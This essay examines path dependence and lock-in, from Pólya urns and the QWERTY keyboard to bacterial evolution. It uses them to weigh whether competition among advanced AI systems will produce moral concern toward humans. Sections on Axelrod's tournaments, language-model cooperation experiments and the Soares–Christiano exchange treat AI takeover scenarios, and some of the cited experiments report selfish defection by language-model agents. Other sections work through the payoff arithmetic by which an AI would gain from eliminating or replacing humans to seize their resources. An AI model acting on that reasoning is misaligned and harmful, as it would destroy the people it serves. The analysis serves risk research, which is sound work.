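# Path dependence and human influence over the outcome of advanced AI

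## The question, and what path dependence means

Researchers and essayists on the long-run future of AI disagree about whether advanced AI systems will come to care about anyone else, and about how far the answer depends on people. Some expect moral concern to arise eventually whatever the makers of AI do. They argue either that systems that cooperate will outcompete systems that cheat and attack, or that any mind that reasons well enough will work out that other beings matter. Critics reply that a powerful early system without moral concern could do harm from which a civilisation cannot recover before competition or reasoning had taken effect. They also argue that several outcomes may be possible, and that what people do when they train the first advanced systems and decide who controls them may determine which one occurs.

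A person can accept one of the two replies without the other. Someone who believes that every civilisation that lasts long enough ends up decent could still worry a great deal about which ones last. It is also possible to think catastrophe unlikely but expect early decisions to have permanent effects.

An AI agent is a system that acts, for instance by running programs, sending messages or operating machines, with little step-by-step instruction. Its goal is the result its actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change. In this sense a chess program has the goal of checkmate, whether or not it has feelings. An unaligned system is one whose goals or conduct depart from what its makers or users intend. Moral concern, a separate property, means giving weight to the interests of others for their own sake, including others who can neither reward nor punish. A system that faithfully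 serves a tyrant is aligned with him but may have no moral concern for anybody. If it refused his orders out of concern for his victims, it would count as unaligned.

### Path dependence, convergence and lock-in

A process is path dependent when its final outcome could have been different if different events, often early ones, had happened along the way. The economic historian Paul David brought the idea into mainstream economics in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), using a similar definition. He stressed that the influential events may be remote in time and largely a matter of chance. In a convergent process, by contrast, different starting points lead to the same outcome. Douglas Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that foresight makes no difference to where such a process ends, because the outcome is the same whatever people expect or do along the way.

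Lock-in, which is harder to define, here means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This follows the definition in "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if people had good reason to be unsure beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and much less reason afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. The world can still change after lock-in. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant world power after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. The winner's form of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, yet the result of the contest could still determine which range of futures followed.

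MacAskill regards some cases as central to lock-in that the everyday definition, a state nobody can escape, leaves out. For example, rulers might be able to change their society but never want to. He also concedes that the better definition is imprecise, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear, and he treats lock-in as a high degree of predictable path dependence. In *Position*, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" to mean people's growing reliance on AI systems and the loss of skill that comes with it, which is a separate worry.

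### Two urns

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of path dependence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles, but at a different value in each run. Before the first draw, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The same pattern appears after only two draws, when two reds have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, two blues have the same probability, and one of each colour has the remaining 1/3.

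When the urn holds n balls and a share p of them are red, a red draw has probability p and raises the share by (1 − p)/(n + 1). A blue draw has probability 1 − p and lowers it by p/(n + 1). These changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities, so the best forecast of the final share is always the present share. The forecast is 1/2 at the start and rises to 2/3 after a first red draw, when the urn holds two red balls and one blue.

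If the urn instead starts with fifty balls of each colour, the same red draw leaves 51 red balls out of 101, and the forecast rises by about half a percentage point. Early draws have a large effect only because the urn holds few balls. Even in the two-ball urn, blue still finishes in the majority in one out of four runs that begin with a red draw.

The urn also illustrates why lock-in happens gradually. At the beginning, any final share of red is equally likely. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, about 95% of possible continuations end with red between 40% and 60%. This narrowing is the combined effect of many draws rather than any single one.

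The urn converges if we change one rule and add a ball of the *opposite* colour after putting the drawn ball back. A first red draw then leaves one red and two blue, which makes blue the likelier draw and red the likelier addition. Imbalances therefore tend to shrink, and the red share always approaches one half. By the time this urn holds 100 balls, the first draw shifts the expected share by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

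Making the feedback stronger than Pólya's has the opposite effect. David cites a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues on urns in which the leading colour's advantage grows without limit. In these urns, one colour eventually takes a share of 100%, but nobody can predict which. For instance, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count, blue is never drawn in more than half of the runs whose first draw is red.

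Much of the dispute about AI is over which urn better resembles the world. People who expect competition to produce moral concern are in effect choosing the urn that tends to one half, because they claim that departures from moral concern correct themselves. Even if they are right, a catastrophe could end the process before the correction happens.

### Sensitive to early events, hard to reverse, bad

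Discussions of path dependence often conflate three properties: sensitivity to early events, difficulty of reversal, and a bad result. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) treated them separately. His list of features for a model of technologies that compete for users included "non-ergodicity", meaning that small events do not always average out, as well as the inflexibility of the outcome and its possible inefficiency.

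Any of the three can occur alone. Which side of the road a country drives on depends a lot on historical accident, but Sweden changed sides in 1967, and neither side is worse than the other. An outcome can also be hard to reverse even when early events make little difference to it. *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (Reddel, 2020) closely ties path dependence to decisions that are very hard to undo, then models how openly AI developers share their work. Because the model has only one lock-in, at maximum openness, its result is closer to convergence than to path dependence, even if that lock-in is hard to leave.

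A bad result doesn't require an accident either. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) includes an example that Puffert reproduces. Technique A gives its first user a payoff of 10, which rises by one point for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technique B gives its first user only 4, but its payoff rises by three points for every ten adopters. After ninety adoptions, B would give 31 and A only 19. Each newcomer considers only current payoffs, so the first chooses A and everyone later does the same, whatever order they arrive in. The first thirty or so users do better than if everyone had chosen B, but later users do worse, and once enough people have adopted A, the total payoff is lower than it might have been.

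The bad result is still avoidable. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected, as Puffert reports, that a firm that owned technique B could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. On the figures above, the firm would have to win over only about twenty early users before B became the better choice for everyone who followed. So a process can be unaffected by chance and still be changed fairly easily by someone who sees where it is heading.

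Paths also vary in how hard they are to reverse. Crouch and Farrell (2002), in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?*, complained that scholars of political institutions treated path dependence as a kind of fate and so could not explain change. They pointed out that alternative paths remain possible in the Pólya urn model, and that people may take such paths when they see a need to.

### The keyboard dispute

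Economists have argued most fiercely over the case of the typewriter keyboard. In David's telling, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes filed for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard so that the metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout now called QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and some came with a layout called "Ideal" whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began offering it too.

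David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors fitted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists memorized one layout, so they wanted to learn the one that offices owned, and offices wanted machines that typists could use. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made the next one a little more likely. Retraining people was expensive while refitting machines was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David compared the process to an urn with strong feedback and concluded that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

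Arthur's 1989 paper also models this kind of contest numerically. Half the adopters prefer technique A by two points and half prefer B by two points, and each technique gains a point for every ten earlier adopters. Once either technique leads by more than twenty adoptions, even people who initially preferred the other choose the leader, and the contest is over. If the two kinds of adopter arrive at random, a first adoption of A raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52%, and a lead of ten raises it to about 74%. Each early adoption has a small effect on the odds, but together these effects can decide the outcome.

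Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed that QWERTY was the wrong system. They found virtually no evidence that it is inferior to the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, the usual example of a better layout that lost. David had relied on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, according to which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually obtained the Navy report, as they recount in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

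The Navy's experimenters scored Dvorak and QWERTY typists differently. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others practised further on QWERTY and gained 28%. The experimenters compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, he ran the experiment. The Library of Congress (2023) still gives a figure of about 74% in its account of the test.

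Strong ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration, the agency that considered new typewriters for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on the new keyboard. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. In 1956 the agency stayed with QWERTY. The sample was small, and a trial of experienced typists tests whether to switch, not which layout would have been better to adopt in 1890. Other estimates put QWERTY at a modest disadvantage. Puffert cites a range of 2% to 6%, which Liebowitz and Margolis drew from ergonomic studies, and an estimate of about 10% by the ergonomist Donald Norman.

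The critics were less successful in challenging David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that a famous 1888 typing contest in Cincinnati, which popular histories credit with deciding the matter, was one of many. The following year, a typist named Thomas Osborne reached 142 words a minute on a non-QWERTY Caligraph. But the mechanism David proposed depended on typing lessons, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed it directly. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that the layout came from deliberate design and a strategy for protecting intellectual property. That would make it less accidental, although a deliberate choice can also set a path.

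Puffert concludes that history probably helped select QWERTY and that switching now would not be worthwhile, which seems about right. The keyboard is reasonable evidence that early events can select a standard that is then hard to leave, but weak evidence that the result is seriously bad. David had warned that his story was an illustration and did not establish how common path dependence is.

### Replaying evolution

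Biologists have had a similar argument about life on Earth. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old, and playing it again. He expected different survivors each time, and hardly ever anything like a human being. Simon Conway Morris, whose research on the same fossils Gould had used, disagreed in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) and *Life's Solution* (2003). He argued that separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions, as vertebrates and octopuses did with camera-like eyes. He thought that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

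Nobody can rerun the Cambrian, but the microbiologist Richard Lenski found a way to repeat evolution in bacteria. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain and began transferring them every day to fresh flasks with a little glucose, freezing samples along the way. All twelve evolved larger cells and came to grow faster than their ancestor in those conditions. These shared changes fit Conway Morris's view that evolution tends to converge on similar outcomes. But the flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot consume in the presence of oxygen, and by about 31,500 generations only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to feed on it.

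In a study published in 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether this was a rare event that could have happened at any time, or whether it depended on the population's earlier history. They thawed ancestors from different dates and let them evolve again. No citrate-eaters appeared among trillions of cells from the original ancestor and the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples produced them more readily, which suggests that some earlier mutation, in place by generation 20,000, had made the change more likely.

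In a later experiment, reported in 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich found that *E. coli* repeatedly evolved the ability to grow on citrate when selected directly for it, in some cases within a hundred generations. This suggests that strong enough selection can make a history-dependent outcome routine, though it does not overturn the results of the replays, which concerned Lenski's conditions. Whether evolution converges therefore depends on the trait, how strongly selection favors it, and how long the process runs. AI systems with very different origins might converge on skill at planning, for example, but that would not be evidence that they converge on moral concern.

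### When an early choice counts as influence

Path dependence by itself gives nobody any influence. No one chose the mutations in Lenski's flasks. MacAskill asks three things of an effect before he will count it as a way of improving the long-run future: it could easily have failed to occur, it lasts, and it predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. Human influence needs one more condition, that a person or group was in a position to choose. That makes four:

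1. The outcome could have differed. If every route leads to the same place, early choices affect only how long the journey takes and who gets hurt on it.
2. Someone could have chosen otherwise. An option that exists on paper may be one that no firm or government under pressure from rivals could afford to take.
3. The effect was foreseeable, at least on average, so that a person who wanted a better outcome had some reason to pick one option over another.
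4. The effect lasts. MacAskill's standard is demanding: a meaningful fraction of the time for which civilisation itself lasts.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, easily meets three of them. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the 4-foot-8½-inch gauge he knew from a mining tramway. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that over half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, though many engineers would prefer a broader one. The company could have hired the other team, the world's railways would then probably look different, and the effect has lasted nearly two centuries. But foresight was missing. Early builders were mostly thinking about local traffic and had little idea that their lines would join into continental networks, so whoever awarded the contract shaped the world's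 railways without intending to.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people who can foresee a bad path, and can coordinate, have a strong incentive to avoid it. Puffert answers that the important cases are those where people could not foresee it. If both are right, bad paths are most likely to survive where people lack foresight, which is also where deliberate influence is weakest. Anyone who hopes to steer AI therefore has to find choices whose effects are clear enough to act on while the outcome is still open.

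A different doubt is whether any outcome would last. Civilisations have always changed, and hardly anything that rulers or reformers wanted in the distant past still holds. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. He thinks civilisations have kept changing for reasons that new technology could remove: people die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and they cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death.

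## The argument that competition will make AI systems cooperative

If competition corrects bad behaviour among AI systems, it matters less how their makers start them off. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007), argued at length that competition could favour moral machines. The science writer Michael Chorost made a related case in Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016), drawing on the futurist John Smart. Put together, the argument goes like this:

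1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will deal with one another and with people again and again.
2. They will recognise one another and remember who cheated.
3. Cheats will lose partners or suffer punishment, so honest systems will do better over time.
4. Systems that do better will last longer and leave more copies or successors, so their dispositions will spread. This is selection, the process by which traits that help their bearers persist or multiply become more common.
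5. The dispositions that spread will amount to morality, and humans will benefit from it.

Hall expected a wide variety of AIs because companies and armies would build them for different purposes. He also expected about a decade to pass between the first general systems able to improve themselves and clearly superhuman ones. He thought software could be more reliably honest than people. An AI could keep track of far more partners than a person can, and could let others inspect its program as a guarantee of how it would behave. It also has no natural lifespan, so it could not count on dying before anyone discovered its cheating. Hall thought honest systems would form groups, trade among themselves and outcompete the cheats.

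Chorost relies more on people to do the punishing. A new AI would need to bargain for goods in an economy that humans dominate, and would meet resistance whenever it behaved badly, so it would have to learn right from wrong to survive. Reasoning would then widen its morality, a process the philosopher Peter Singer compares to an escalator. Smart, whom Chorost quotes, expects AIs to be "vastly more responsible, regulated, and self-restrained than human beings". The argument Chorost quotes for this is that if morality arises inevitably in all intelligent collectives, it must grow as their computing capacity grows. Most of the dispute is over whether morality does arise inevitably. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, recalls making a similar proposal, that advanced intelligence everywhere may be "developmentally-fated" to venture into "inner space".

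Hall is the most cautious of the three. He expected plenty of selfish AIs whatever anyone did, but he still gave early choices a large role and wanted builders to give the first systems a conscience. He thought evolution might produce a similar morality if AIs lived in an environment like ours, but that a morality people had built in from the start should be stable there too.

### Wanting without feeling

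Chorost's essay starts from the claim that an AI cannot threaten anyone until it can feel. He argues that a system has to feel in order to want anything, and that without wants it has no reason to act. His example was AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go but could not decide that it would rather play chess. In his view, once a system has wants, people would teach it morals through rewards and punishments, because these would matter to it.

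Developers have built agents that pursue goals without first settling whether those agents feel anything. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed six language-model agents in games that pit private gain against the common good, and told them to collect as many points as they could. The agents worked out which moves scored well, and where the rules allowed it, they drafted contracts and voted on them. In single-round games, the newer models nearly always took the selfish option. Chorost could answer that the experimenters supplied the goal, and that a system without feelings would never come up with one of its own. That may be true, but a system pursuing a goal it was given can still harm people who are in its way.

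Selection can also change how agents behave without the agents wanting anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their instructions. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent that had an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents did not know how the market paid, got no feedback and had no memory. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In another market, which ignored errors and charged only for the amount of text an agent produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Without selection, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that was indistinguishable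 from chance over ten runs. If moral dispositions spread through a market in this way, it will be because they are profitable or because they accompany other traits that are.

Chorost imagines producing an AI with feelings by sealing robots into a large spaceship with an ecosystem to maintain, letting the successful ones multiply and recycling the rest over many generations. Another problem with this plan is that it mentions no humans aboard, so if the robots developed a sense of fairness, they would have developed it toward one another.

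### Axelrod's tournaments

The idea that cheats do worse in the long run draws heavily on the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whom Hall cites. Axelrod studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

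Axelrod invited other researchers to submit programs for a tournament in which every game lasted 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that it averaged 504 points a game. Two players who always cooperated would each score 600, and two who always defected would each score 200.

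Tit-for-tat never outscores the player it is facing, because it never defects more often than its opponent. It won the tournament by getting many different programs to cooperate with it, while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores. The result therefore applies best where total points matter, and is less encouraging for a struggle for supremacy, where a player needs to be ahead of its rival.

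### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w. Two tit-for-tat players then each expect 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well when w is 1/2 or more.

A subtler cheat alternates between defecting and cooperating. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²), and it is deterred only if w is at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these cheats can do better than tit-for-tat among tit-for-tat players, no other strategy can. So with these payoffs, tit-for-tat resists invasion only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3, which means games must last at least three rounds on average.

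Meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that cooperation will start. If w = 0.9, games last ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each, and two defectors get 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 14 and the tit-for-tat player gets 9. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat outscores defection only when it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. Below that share, defectors do better and tit-for-tat dies out. With w = 2/3, the threshold is a third.

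This resembles the urn in which the leading colour pulls further ahead more than the one that always returns to one half. A population of AI systems that started out suspicious enough could stay that way. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about a wider class of games, in which everyone defecting remains a stable outcome however long the future is. Hall's self-selecting groups offer a way out, because cooperators who seek one another out can succeed in very small numbers. With w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player surrounded by defectors does better than they do if just over one in 21 of its games is against another tit-for-tat player.

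Cooperation can also decay after it has become established. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, noted that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about how stable cooperation is. One difficulty is that a player who always cooperates scores exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as they do, so such players can become common by chance. At w = 0.9, a defector scores 50 points against each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, defecting again scores better than cooperating.

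### Experiments with language models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this kind of contest with Axelrod's payoffs and four recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into short programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents in which higher scorers were more likely to leave copies. Each simulation ran until one attitude had taken over, and there were 500 for every combination of model, prompt style and starting population.

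When the population started with four agents of each attitude, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations. In the other two, it narrowly lost to the neutral attitude, but neutral agents mostly cooperated. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression still won less often than the 67% expected by chance, in some cases only 12% of the time.

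That advantage nearly vanished when an aggressive majority was combined with errors. Zúñiga Bolívar reversed each player's chosen move 10% of the time, and aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Errors hurt strategies like tit-for-tat because one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes slip spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round, instead of the 3 they would get without errors.

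Tewolde and colleagues tested the same agents under different rules. They scored cooperation from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). Across four games, agents that met only once scored 7%. When they had an 80% chance of meeting the same partner again and could see the last three rounds, they scored 59%. The researchers then simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. This amplified whatever behaviour the rules already made profitable, raising cooperation to 99% in the repeated games but lowering it from 7% to 2% in the one-round games.

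Letting agents vet strangers by their records, as Hall hoped AIs would, worked less well. When agents met a new partner each round and could read about its recent conduct, they reached only 32%, or 23% if the record also covered the conduct of that partner's earlier partners. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Contracts that required players to pay one another for particular moves raised the figure to 80%, though the experiment enforced the payments.

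Cooperation seems even harder in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who picked AI assistants and tended to copy whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone ended up with little. In one of their games, a player who contributes gives up one point, and the whole group shares two points equally. A contributor gets half a point back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated, so they cannot punish a cheat without punishing everybody.

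The outcome also depends on which model the agents run on. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give resources away and the better-off half of each generation survived. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among agents built on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues caution that the way agents rewrote their strategies could have caused some of the change. Still, the same rules led to opposite results for models from different companies, whereas a convergent process would have led to similar results.

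### When one side can end the game

In all these games, the worst a player can do to its partner in a round is defect, and the partner can respond in the next. Suppose one player can also eliminate the other and take its resources, which brings 5 points at once, like an ordinary successful defection, and then x points in every later round. If the chance of another round is still 0.9, including for the survivor, cooperation is still worth 30 points and elimination is worth 5 + 9x. Elimination is therefore better for the player if x is above about 2.8.

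If the seized resources yield 4 points a round, elimination brings 41 points instead of 30. Raising the chance of another round to 0.99 makes it 401 instead of 300, so the gain grows from 11 points to 101. A crime that leaves nobody able to punish it becomes more attractive as the future gets longer, because the survivor has more time to benefit from it. Hall thought that an unlimited lifespan would encourage honesty because a crime would have to stay hidden forever, but hiding it is unnecessary if nobody is left who can punish it.

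If a failed attack earns the 14 points of an ordinary defector and a successful one earns 41, an attacker needs about a 59% chance of success before attacking beats cooperating. Retaliation by third parties would raise that figure. Deterrence can therefore work among systems of similar strength, and it could also protect a weak party with strong allies, but it does little for a weak party on its own.

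Hall saw much of this problem. Under the heading "The Bad News", he wrote that AIs could differ in ability far more than humans do, and that these differences could depend more on which AIs got an early advantage in acquiring resources. He admitted that this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". He was writing about gaps between AIs, but a gap between superhuman AIs and people would have the same effect.

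### Trade between unequals

Hall's answer for humans is the law of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, and Joe gets twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve.

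You and Joe both gain from trading because making a doohickey takes you as long as making two widgets, but takes Joe only as long as making one. Any price between one and two widgets benefits you both, and Hall sets it at one and a half. At that price you, the stronger party, gain four widgets a day, or half an hour's output. Even at the lowest price Joe could accept, you would gain only an hour's output.

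If the stronger party were a hundred times as productive, Joe would still have only eight doohickeys to sell, so at the same price trading with him would still bring in four widgets, which the stronger party could then make in 18 seconds.

Hall's example leaves out the option of replacing Joe. Suppose the stronger party in the original example could use Joe's workshop, and the resources that keep him alive, to run a copy of itself. The copy would make 64 widgets a day, sixteen times the gain from trading with Joe. Comparative advantage shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than taking his resources. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He writes that a capable enough AI stops trading with you once it can "rearrange your atoms into an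 even better trading partner".

Hall also argues that robbery pays badly in a modern economy. He cites 2006 World Bank estimates that about 80% of wealth in rich countries was intangible, mostly people's skills and the value of their institutions. A thief cannot carry these off, and would destroy much of their value by killing the people. That is a good reason for humans not to plunder one another, but an AI that was better than people at every job would have much less use for human skills, and could still take the land, energy and machinery that make up the other 20%.

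### Reciprocity and moral concern

Even if AI systems did cooperate reliably with everyone who could help or hurt them, this would only be reciprocity, whereas moral concern also covers those who can do neither.

Human treatment of animals shows the difference. Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the horses that remained after losing their economic use are there because some people like having them. Cows remain numerous partly because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something people find more useful. Humans were already very good at cooperating with one another when the car arrived, but this did not keep horses in work or prevent the loss of most of their population. Hall himself mentions that humans exterminated their nearest relatives as they spread across the globe.

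But some people do care about animals, and they are products of evolution too. Chorost mentions rats that save a drowning companion when they could be eating chocolate. Perhaps real concern develops as a by-product of selection for cooperation, because someone who actually cares is a more dependable partner than someone who recalculates whether to cooperate each time. Hall similarly thinks that strong human emotions evolved to hold people to commitments they would break if they acted on cool calculation.

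This seems to me the best reason to think competition could produce more than reciprocity, but it may not apply to AI. Hall expects AIs to manage without strong emotions because they could offer other guarantees, such as programs open to inspection. If so, they would have less need for the feelings from which human concern may have grown. Selection would also favour concern for partners who can choose whom they deal with, and humans might not be among those partners for long. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that repeated play alone did not consistently keep agents cooperating. Adding competition between groups did, but the cooperation was within each group.

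Tewolde and colleagues' experiment shows how far agents can cooperate without moral concern. When the experimenters had another model classify the agents' written reasoning, the most common justifications were the agent's own payoff and the strategic logic of the game. The instructions told the agents to maximise their own points, so we can infer little from this about how they would behave without that instruction. But the result does mean that a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence that a system would treat people well once they had nothing to offer it.

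### The cost of sparing humans

A powerful AI might not need much moral concern to leave people alive. Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because people might build a rival superintelligence. In a reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month.

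Christiano argued that if keeping humans around took so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for doing so would be enough for the AI to spare them. People spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment and on many other things they care about only slightly. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought it hard to be confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that made it. However, a weak preference *against* humans would likewise be enough for an AI not to spare them, and Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

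Soares had already claimed in his post that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. In his reply to Christiano, he agreed that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans". But it might satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it to suit their tastes. Christiano's figures don't resolve this objection, because they concern how few resources it would take to spare humans, not what the AI would want to preserve.

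Leaving humans alone is a small sacrifice only if the AI is also secure. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days makes almost no long-run difference to AI systems as a whole, but one system that moves a few days faster than its rival might end up with a much larger share of everything. An AI's slight concern for humans is therefore most likely to protect them when a single AI is firmly in charge or several have made a lasting peace. In the competitive world that Hall's argument requires, an AI could lose far more by leaving humans alone.

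## What competition might reward instead

Hall expected competition among AI systems to reward honesty, because systems that cheat would run out of partners. In 2013 Paul Christiano gave a reason for optimism that does not depend on repeated dealings. He claimed that competition stops favouring particular values among agents that plan far enough ahead, so moral concern can survive even if it gives no competitive advantage.

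An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself would both first need to survive, gather resources and stop the other from taking everything. The first agent would be foolish to start making people happy while its rival expanded unchecked. The two would behave differently only once their resources were secure, so until then selection could not favor one over the other based on how they act.

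Christiano gave two reasons why biological evolution has not worked this way. First, animals don't plan backwards from distant goals. An animal that eats, mates and defends its young leaves descendants without thinking about them, so evolution shaped these short-sighted drives directly. Second, animals pass on their values unreliably, as do people and the institutions they leave behind, as MacAskill also observed. An AI system, however, might plan over centuries and build successors that share its values exactly.

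### Selection for patience

Such agents could still differ in how much they care about the distant future, which would affect who ends up with the resources. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, quotes Christiano's conclusion that "what natural selection selects for is patience." An investor who is happy to wait spends less now and owns more later. People who care what government looks like in a century will use their influence to shape it, while others pursue victories this year.

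Suppose patient people own 1% of all wealth, and their holdings grow 4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The ratio of patient to other wealth starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(0.04t) over t years. Patient people would own half of all wealth when that factor reaches 99, after about 115 years, and 99% after about 230 years. If the gap were only one point, reaching half would take about 460 years.

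A gap of four points is hard to maintain for a century, because taxes, wars and heirs who spend the money can all close it. Christiano accepted that such obstacles might persist indefinitely, but still called the tendency "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

Patient people could want terrible things, but Christiano guessed that the part of human preferences that looks centuries ahead resembles people's stated moral views, because most selfish wants concern the near future. He thought that a future built on a mixture of everyone's long-term preferences might be ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that he was drawing mostly on academics and intellectuals. If he was right, spreading good values matters less than preventing disruptions that would stop the process.

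### Patient fanatics

Crawford objects that Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have also cared about the distant future. To see what happens when such people compete with altruists, he uses the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group propagates, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups, weighted by their shares. A group's share grows if it propagates faster than average. The ratio between any two groups' shares therefore grows at the difference between their rates, whatever the other groups do. The wealth example has two groups whose rates differ by 0.04.

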